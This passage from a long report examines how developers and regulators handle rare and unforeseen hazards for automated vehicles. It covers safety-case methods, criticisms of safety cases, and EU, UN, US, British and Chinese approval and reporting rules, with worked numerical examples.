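Nolte and colleagues point out that ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to trace requirements from the whole vehicle down to the AI model but gives no specific method for doing so. Abbaspour and colleagues' example requirements show how easily the units get confused. They require software to decide at least five times a second whether the car is inside its ODD, to be right at least 99% of the time, and to be wrong no more than once in ten hours. Five decisions a second make 180,000 in ten hours, so 99% accuracy would allow 1,800 errors rather than the one permitted.

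The paper's example target for the whole vehicle is one undesired event per million kilometres. At 100 km/h, one wrong decision every ten hours is one per 1,000 kilometres, so the car meets the target only if at least 999 out of 1,000 wrong decisions are harmless. Abbaspour and colleagues would estimate the actual risk from tests and tighten the requirements if it was too high. This is sensible, but the tests would have to show that no more than one wrong decision in 1,000 leads to an undesired event.

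### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

The construction worker's misses are visible only because Borg and colleagues published results for separate groups, or slices, of the data. Hüger (2026), in *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC*, proposes giving such slices a weight and using them to decide which images to examine first. The weight of a slice is proportional to

severity × exposure × overreliance / detectability.

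Overreliance is the danger that people trust the system too much because its average is good. An image's score is the sum of the weights of its slices. In Hüger's trial, the weights were 0.23 for a pedestrian near a vehicle that might hide them, 0.15 for a small or distant pedestrian and 0.08 for a crowd, so an image with all three scored 0.46.

Hüger, of the software company CARIAD, selected 200 of 1,000 images in this way. In 98.5% of them, a small detector missed at least one pedestrian and the image belonged to one of the risky slices. Both were true of 34.0% of a random sample of 200. This comparison overstates the method's advantage, because only 366 of the 1,000 images belonged to any slice, so a random sample was unlikely to score much above 37%. The detector missed a smaller share of pedestrians in the selected images, 87.3% compared with 95.5%. The method is good at finding crowded,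 complicated scenes for people to inspect, but the trial doesn't show that each pedestrian in them is harder to detect.

Hüger's rule that developers should publish each result with a list of the slices that have too little data may be more useful. The 1,000 images included only two at night and three with glare, so a good average would have shown almost nothing about either condition. A language model suggested the slices and Hüger reviewed them. This process can help a team remember obvious hazards such as school buses, but a hazard left out at both steps gets no slice and therefore no weight.

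A safety case usually isn't updated when the weather changes. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) propose that the vehicle update its confidence as it drives. Their example is an automated parking system. Engineers start with a hazard, such as hitting a pedestrian, and trace its causes back to measurable conditions, including rain, fog, lighting and speed. A Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities, combines these conditions with uncertainty about the model and its data.

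Suppose a detector finds 99.9% of pedestrians in clear air and 95% in dense fog. If sensor data indicate a 20% probability of dense fog, the expected detection rate is 0.8 × 99.9% + 0.2 × 95%, or 98.9%. Misses are then about 11 times as likely as in clear air, and the car could slow down or stop. This calculation connects the ODD with the car's current measurements. But the network contains only the conditions engineers put into it, so a ladder on a sunny day would not reduce its confidence.

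Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance also use simulated drives to automatically refine the limits of the operational design domain (ODD). In some conditions, the published rules put the car outside its ODD above 43.79 km/h, but inside it again above 56.64 km/h if there is little rain. An engineer would want to know why driving faster would make the car safer before accepting such a rule.

Abbaspour and colleagues at Qualcomm want to extend the analysis to components that developers have treated as irrelevant to safety. ISO 26262 rates a hazard by its severity, how often people are exposed to it and how easily they can control it. The standard labels hazards with low combined ratings QM, for quality management, and requires no special safety measures for them.

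In one example, a driver-assistance system allows hands-off driving on motorways. Its perception software misclassifies a road beside the motorway as the motorway, so the system offers the feature. The driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane and hits something. ISO 26262 rates this hazard as QM because the situation is uncommon and the driver remains responsible. ISO 21448 still requires assessing the residual risk, because the crash could cause a severe injury that the driver can't always prevent.

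The argument is persuasive, although the paper assumes that the risk in its example is too high and doesn't measure it. The argument is even stronger for driverless cars, because when nobody can take over, the same hazard moves from QM to the lowest of the four safety levels in ISO 26262, even if it is no more frequent or severe. But fully analysing every AI component would take a lot of work and might leave engineers less time for the most dangerous ones.

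### Reasons to distrust a safety case

People who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has long criticised safety cases for encouraging this confirmation bias, and would rather engineers looked for ways the system could be unsafe. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. A review led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that preparing the aircraft's safety case had become largely a paperwork exercise, and that the people doing it had widely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades.

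One way to account for unknown hazards is to include explicit counter-arguments, called defeaters, in the safety argument. For each claim, someone has to write down how it could be false and then look for evidence. For the claim that SMIRK identifies pedestrians regardless of appearance, an obvious defeater is that the monitor may reject people in unfamiliar clothes. A reviewer who had read this defeater would have compared the three figures and found the construction worker.

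This works less well for unknown hazards. The defeater "there may be a hazard that we haven't listed" is always true, and no analysis can remove it. The developer can only limit how much it matters, with evidence such as a low crash rate or a falling number of new surprises.

Another objection is that nobody can refute some of the claims. If a company claims that its car handles all reasonably foreseeable hazards, it can say after any crash that the hazard was not reasonably foreseeable. Safety performance indicators answer this objection well if the company sets the thresholds before release and can't quietly relax them later.

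SMIRK shows why someone has to check the thresholds. Its written requirements allow two or more misses in at most 1% of five-frame sequences, but its results table uses a limit of 3%. With the monitor switched on, the result was 2.3%, which meets only the 3% limit. One of the two limits may be a mistake, but whether SMIRK passes depends on which one is right.

Developers usually choose and pay the independent reviewers who should catch such problems, so a reviewer who rejects too many safety cases may lose customers. In the Nimrod case, an independent adviser also failed to stop the flawed work. Engineers who had not developed SMIRK's model did its final verification, but their firm belonged to the same project. The industrial partners were so worried about liability that the team removed most of the record of which partner contributed what.

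Defenders of safety cases reply that companies also pay their financial auditors, and that professional rules and liability keep most auditors honest. Developers know their systems best, so an outside assessor would need their help anyway. An authority could reduce the conflict of interest by choosing the assessor itself and charging the developer.

Publishing detailed results would also help. Because Borg and colleagues did so, anyone can recount the images in which their system missed the construction worker. Outsiders can't make the same check if a company publishes only a summary of its safety case.

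## What do regulators require?

What a developer has to prove about rare hazards, and to whom, depends on where the car will drive.

| Rules | Who decides before release | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | A national approval authority | In force since 2022, amended in March 2026 |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | A national approval authority | Not yet in force |
| United States, federal | The manufacturer | Voluntary guidance under revision |
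| California | State agencies, through permits | In force |
| Great Britain | The government | Act passed in 2024, not fully in force |
| China | The government | National rules that build on the UN draft |

### Unexpected but foreseeable

The EU's rules cover driverless vehicles that serve a defined area, drive a fixed route or park themselves. The European Commission sorts the situations these vehicles encounter into nominal, critical and failure scenarios. Critical scenarios include "unexpected conditions with an exceptionally low probability of occurrence", as well as heavy rain, glare and misunderstandings between people.

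That definition covers a ladder on a motorway and perhaps hazards that nobody has listed. But the ADS has to handle only those critical scenarios that are "reasonably foreseeable" within its operational design domain (ODD).

*Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona et al., 2024) is voluntary guidance from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It interprets "reasonably foreseeable" in terms of what people can conceive of. A manufacturer can describe how its car responds to unlikely events, such as an aeroplane landing on a motorway. The guidance advises authorities to treat any situation the manufacturer leaves out as beyond the system's capabilities. This makes the paperwork clearer, but cars may still encounter the situations left out.

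The authority also has to carry out or witness physical tests. In one, the car must avoid an object it can't drive over, such as a dustbin, a fallen bicycle or a ball. In another, it must not brake hard for something harmless, such as a manhole lid or a small branch. The authority chooses the test parameters and can request additional scenarios, such as a ladder on the track.

Some requirements have numbers. If another road user cuts in, the car has to avoid a collision when the time to collision is at least

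v / (2β) + ρ + τ/2,

where v is the closing speed, β the braking deceleration, ρ the reaction time and τ the time the brakes take to reach full force. For an ordinary car, the European Commission assumes 6 metres per second squared, 0.1 seconds and 0.3 seconds. At 50 km/h the limit is 1.41 seconds.

If a pedestrian was hidden from view, the car only has to slow down by 20 km/h before impact. Suppose a ball rolls out from between parked cars and a child follows it. A car that ignores the ball, passes the parked cars at 50 km/h and hits the child at 30 km/h would meet this minimum. The rules also require "anticipatory behaviour" towards hidden pedestrians, which should mean slowing down for the ball, but they don't specify by how much.

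After a crash, the ADS must aim to stop and reach a minimal risk condition. It can resume normal driving once its own checks or a person confirm it is safe. The Cruise robotaxi that dragged a woman was pulling over to reach a safer place, so this rule alone might not have prevented the dragging.

### Documents and spot checks

Assessors mostly review the manufacturer's documents. They examine how the manufacturer searched for hazards and chose its scenarios, and whether its tests cover them reasonably well. They then make spot checks. The manufacturer keeps its most confidential analysis but must let assessors inspect it.

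The manufacturer must show that the car doesn't increase risk compared with manual driving, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. So a car that prevents hundreds of crashes at junctions still fails if it is worse than people at stopping for school buses. But nobody can apply the per-scenario requirement to a scenario that is missing from the list of safety-relevant scenarios.

Approval means the authority considers the residual risk acceptable for the vehicle's release. The manufacturer remains responsible for safety throughout the system's lifetime. It also needs a certificate for its safety management system, meaning the processes and staff training it uses to keep the vehicle safe. The certificate lasts at most three years, and the authority must withdraw it if the manufacturer doesn't promptly correct major problems.

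### One death in ten million hours

The manufacturer sets its own acceptance criterion, taking account of crash data, careful human driving and current technology. In a footnote, the European Commission gives an indicative figure of one death per ten million hours of operation (10⁻⁷ per hour), based on crashes involving buses, coaches, lorries and cars.

To demonstrate this with 95% confidence by driving alone, a fleet would need

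3.0 / 10⁻⁷ = 30 million hours

without a death. A thousand vehicles driving ten hours a day would take 3,000 days, or about eight years. At an average of 20 mph, they would cover 600 million miles, more than twice Waymo's published driverless total.

The law doesn't require such a test. Ciuffo and colleagues stress that the figure is only an example, and that a manufacturer can choose another measure or make a qualitative argument. They suggest comparing a robotaxi with taxis and a shuttle with buses. They point out that crash data include crashes by careless drivers, so a manufacturer might choose a stricter target.

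Suppose drunk, tired and reckless drivers do 5% of the driving but cause 40% of the deaths. Everyone else then has a death rate of 0.60/0.95, or 63% of the average. Using that rate as the target would lengthen the test from 30 million hours to 47 million.

Ciuffo and colleagues recommend estimating the residual risk in each scenario and combining the estimates into a total, though they warn that simply adding them can be misleading. They count unknown scenarios as a source of this risk. They suggest methods including simulating weighted scenarios, which requires a description of each scenario, and replaying recorded drives with new software, which covers only situations the fleet has already encountered. They also suggest splitting a failure into independent weaknesses that developers can measure separately, but this method fails if the weaknesses have a common cause.

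Suppose a developer estimates that its listed scenarios together cause 6 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour. To meet the indicative target, unlisted hazards can cause no more than 4 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour. Showing this by driving alone would take 75 million hours without a death from an unlisted hazard. The developer can avoid that much driving only by using other evidence about unlisted hazards.

### A stricter rule for car parks

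Until 2026, manufacturers could register no more than 1,500 vehicles of each driverless type a year in the EU, under a scheme that exempted the vehicles from some ordinary rules. In March 2026, the European Commission opened the way to unlimited numbers of cars that park themselves and added stricter requirements for the parking system.

These cars may drive at no more than 30 km/h and must avoid all collisions with people or obstacles in their path, with no exemption under the formula for cut-ins. Testers place an object in eight locations, including behind a curve and at the top of a ramp. The object represents the smallest road user the system can detect.

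No car travelling at 30 km/h can avoid someone who steps out a metre ahead. At 5 km/h, a car with the reaction time and braking assumed for the ladder could stop in 0.9 metres. A manufacturer that takes "all collisions" literally therefore has to make the car crawl past every pillar that might hide someone, which is tolerable in a car park but not on a city street.

The manufacturer must also prepare for unexpected incidents and assess planned changes to the car park. This is the ODD restriction discussed earlier, with the addition of a legal duty. The restriction reduces the kinds of surprise a car can encounter, but the main test object represents a person, so a car could pass those tests and still fail to detect a plank on the floor.

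### The UN rules

In June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum voted for two closely related sets of rules. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is also meant for countries with other systems, such as the United States. These countries must put it into national law before it becomes binding.

The United Nations (2026) sent Regulation No. 185 to the participating countries on 30 July, and they have six months to object. It will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave a date of entry into force about a month away, which was too early for this regulation.

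The global regulation on automated driving systems requires manufacturers to have a safety management system, test in simulation, on tracks and on roads, present a safety case, and monitor vehicles after release, according to a summary by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE, *ADS*, 2026). Auditors must examine the management system, and manufacturers must show that their simulations are credible. Each vehicle also needs a recorder for safety data.

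According to a meeting report in UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced*, the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. This approach suits unknown hazards better than a fixed list of tests because an auditor can examine how a company searches for them, although the auditor can approve a thorough search without knowing how many hazards it missed.

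The draft's definition of "other road user" left out animals, and the campaign group Sentient Futures proposed including them. An annex to the draft already listed animal behaviours, and some experts asked whether the change would require cars to respond to insects. The experts postponed the question to a later meeting.

### How careful is a careful driver?

Under the UN rules, an automated driving system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. US manufacturers have objected that there is no measure for this standard. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's note on the draft, confirms that the rules don't prescribe a single performance metric.

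The United Kingdom proposed guidance in May 2026 that would let the manufacturer choose the measure. According to UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), the manufacturer would explain how it determines and applies the standard, taking account of national differences. It could compare the car with a model of a reference driver or assess whether the car behaves as a careful driver would.

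These approaches can give opposite results. Suppose the reference driver takes one second to react and then brakes as hard as the car in the earlier examples. If the car is going 50 km/h when the child runs out 15 metres ahead, this driver hits the child at 48 km/h. An automated car that reacts in half a second hits the child at 35 km/h, so it does better. But the automated car fails if the standard is a careful person, who would have slowed to 30 km/h when the ball appeared and would have stopped after 14 metres.

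Manufacturers have a serious objection to rules that require careful driving without defining how to measure it. A company can't plan its tests if two authorities may judge the same car differently, and a company that chooses its own measure can choose a convenient one. A single numerical limit would also have problems. A limit on crashes per mile barely tests whether a car obeys a police officer's gesture, and a limit on reaction time favors a car that ignores a ball rolling into the road. A published set of worked examples, including the ball, would give manufacturers a firmer standard without reducing careful driving to one number.

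The drafters also couldn't agree on guidance for analysing criticality, roughly how dangerous a test situation is. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) records that they considered several options but reached consensus on none. In the summer of 2026, the group proposed deleting the passage and relying on general guidelines from 2024. Two authorities could therefore still differ on which rare situations to test.

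### Unfinished work

A second phase of UN work is under way. In documents summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom identified requirements in Regulation No. 185 with no specific assessment method, and assessments that match no requirement. It also suggested new rules for what a car should do when it expects remote help and doesn't get it, as happened during the San Francisco power cut.

Japan raised the problem of driving systems that use one AI model for everything from perception to decisions. Such a model may handle traffic more flexibly, but investigators may struggle to reproduce a failure or find its cause. Japan proposed identifying the problems before deciding whether these systems need their own rules.

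The Netherlands proposed an audited management system for AI that would cover training data, tests and changes to models. This would avoid special AI tests and repeat approval of every model update. The proposal has practical appeal because developers release software often. However, a software update made Waymo's cars drive past stopped school buses, so an authority that accepted the Dutch approach would need evidence that the company's own checks can catch such a change before it reaches the fleet.

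### What companies must report after release

In-service monitoring is the part of the rules most likely to reveal hazards that nobody foresaw. In the EU, manufacturers have to collect data from their vehicles and report as follows:

| Deadline | What the manufacturer reports |
|---|---|
| Without delay | Collisions with an injury that needs medical help, an airbag deployment or substantial damage |
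| One month | Driving outside the ODD, failure to reach a minimal risk condition, and changes made to fix a significant new safety problem |
| Every year | Totals for these events and others, such as lost connections and requests for remote help after major failures |

The one-month report must describe any scenario that the manufacturer had not anticipated. If these rules had applied to Waymo, it would probably have had to report the school-bus problem once it changed the software, even though nobody had been hurt. A new scenario that doesn't lead to a change can wait for the annual report.

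Ciuffo and colleagues expect the manufacturer to find the root cause within the month. That's ambitious, given that Waymo took two years from the first known collision with a gate or chain to finish installing improved software.

The UN rules also require manufacturers to report "critical and significant occurrences", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. European Commission researchers are studying measurements that could warn of a crash before it happens. They used an American dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, and the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883, according to GlobalAutoRegs. This means that the measurement ranks a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time.

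This is useful for rear-end collisions, but it wouldn't flag a car that passes a stopped school bus with an empty road ahead.

### The United States

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so no federal official has to review their evidence about rare situations before release. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration relies on investigations and recalls afterwards. Under an order it amended in June 2025, companies must report the most serious crashes involving an automated driving system within five days.

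NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance. On 31 July 2026, it invited comments on possible chapters, and it will accept comments for at least a year. GlobalAutoRegs lists safety cases, remote assistance, roadworks and behaviour after a crash among the topics. These match many of the recorded failures well, but the law will not require companies to follow the final guidance.

The global regulation might eventually lead to firmer requirements in the United States. At a UN meeting in January 2026, the American representative announced that the United States would publish the draft regulation for public comment, according to UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*. The United States would still have to decide which parts to adopt and whether manufacturers could certify their own compliance.

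California is stricter. Companies need permits from its Department of Motor Vehicles to test driverless cars or offer them to the public, and robotaxi companies need a further permit to carry passengers. The department can suspend or restrict a permit, as it did with Cruise in 2023, without waiting for a federal recall.

Since July 2026, California police have also been able to issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The company must pass the notice on to the department. The state then has a record of some dangerous behaviour that causes no crash, but only when an officer sees or learns of it.

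### Great Britain and China

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the British government authorise a vehicle that can drive itself safely and legally. It also requires the government to publish safety principles, which must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and Britain's roads safer than they would be without those vehicles.

A car that is better than the average driver but worse than a careful one would miss the first aim, but it could still meet the second by making the roads safer if it mostly replaced drunk or tired drivers. The Act sets no numerical threshold for either aim, so much depends on the principles and the detailed regulations. The government has planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

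Each authorised vehicle must have a company that is legally responsible for how it drives. The government can demand information, impose fines, and suspend or withdraw the authorisation. Withholding safety information or giving false information can be a crime. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to learn from them rather than to assign blame. This could be particularly useful for rare hazards, because inspectors can study a single event without waiting for a pattern.

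China also approves vehicles before sale. Its representative told the UN working party in January 2026 that the corresponding national regulation builds on the draft global one and adds more detailed provisions, according to UNECE. More detail can help manufacturers know what to test, but more detailed tests for known situations don't necessarily give better evidence about unknown ones.

### Approval first or correction later?

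Requiring approval before release has a clear advantage for hazards that people can name, because a regulator can ask for a test with a school bus, a flooded road or a ladder and refuse approval if the car fails. Under the American system, a car may encounter these hazards on public roads before anyone outside the manufacturer has tested how it handles them.

The advantage is smaller for hazards that nobody can name, because an assessor can only examine how the company searched for them and demand that the car respond safely to uncertainty. Supporters of the American approach can fairly reply that Waymo has a long public record because its cars were allowed to drive. Delaying a car that is safer than human drivers also means that people die in crashes it would have prevented.

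How well a problem can be corrected afterwards depends on how quickly somebody notices it and how many cars are on the road by then. Suppose a fleet's software mishandles a hazard that each car meets once in 10,000 hours, and the company needs 60 days to notice and fix the problem. If each car drives ten hours a day, a fleet of 100 cars will mishandle the hazard about six times before the fix, and a fleet of 3,000 will do so about 180 times.

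This is a strong argument for releasing vehicles in stages, with an authority that can stop the expansion. Either system allows this, since California can restrict permits and a European authority can review monitoring data. But small fleets are slow to encounter the rarest hazards. If each car meets a hazard once in ten million hours, 100 cars would take an average of 27 years to encounter it, while 3,000 cars would take about 11 months.
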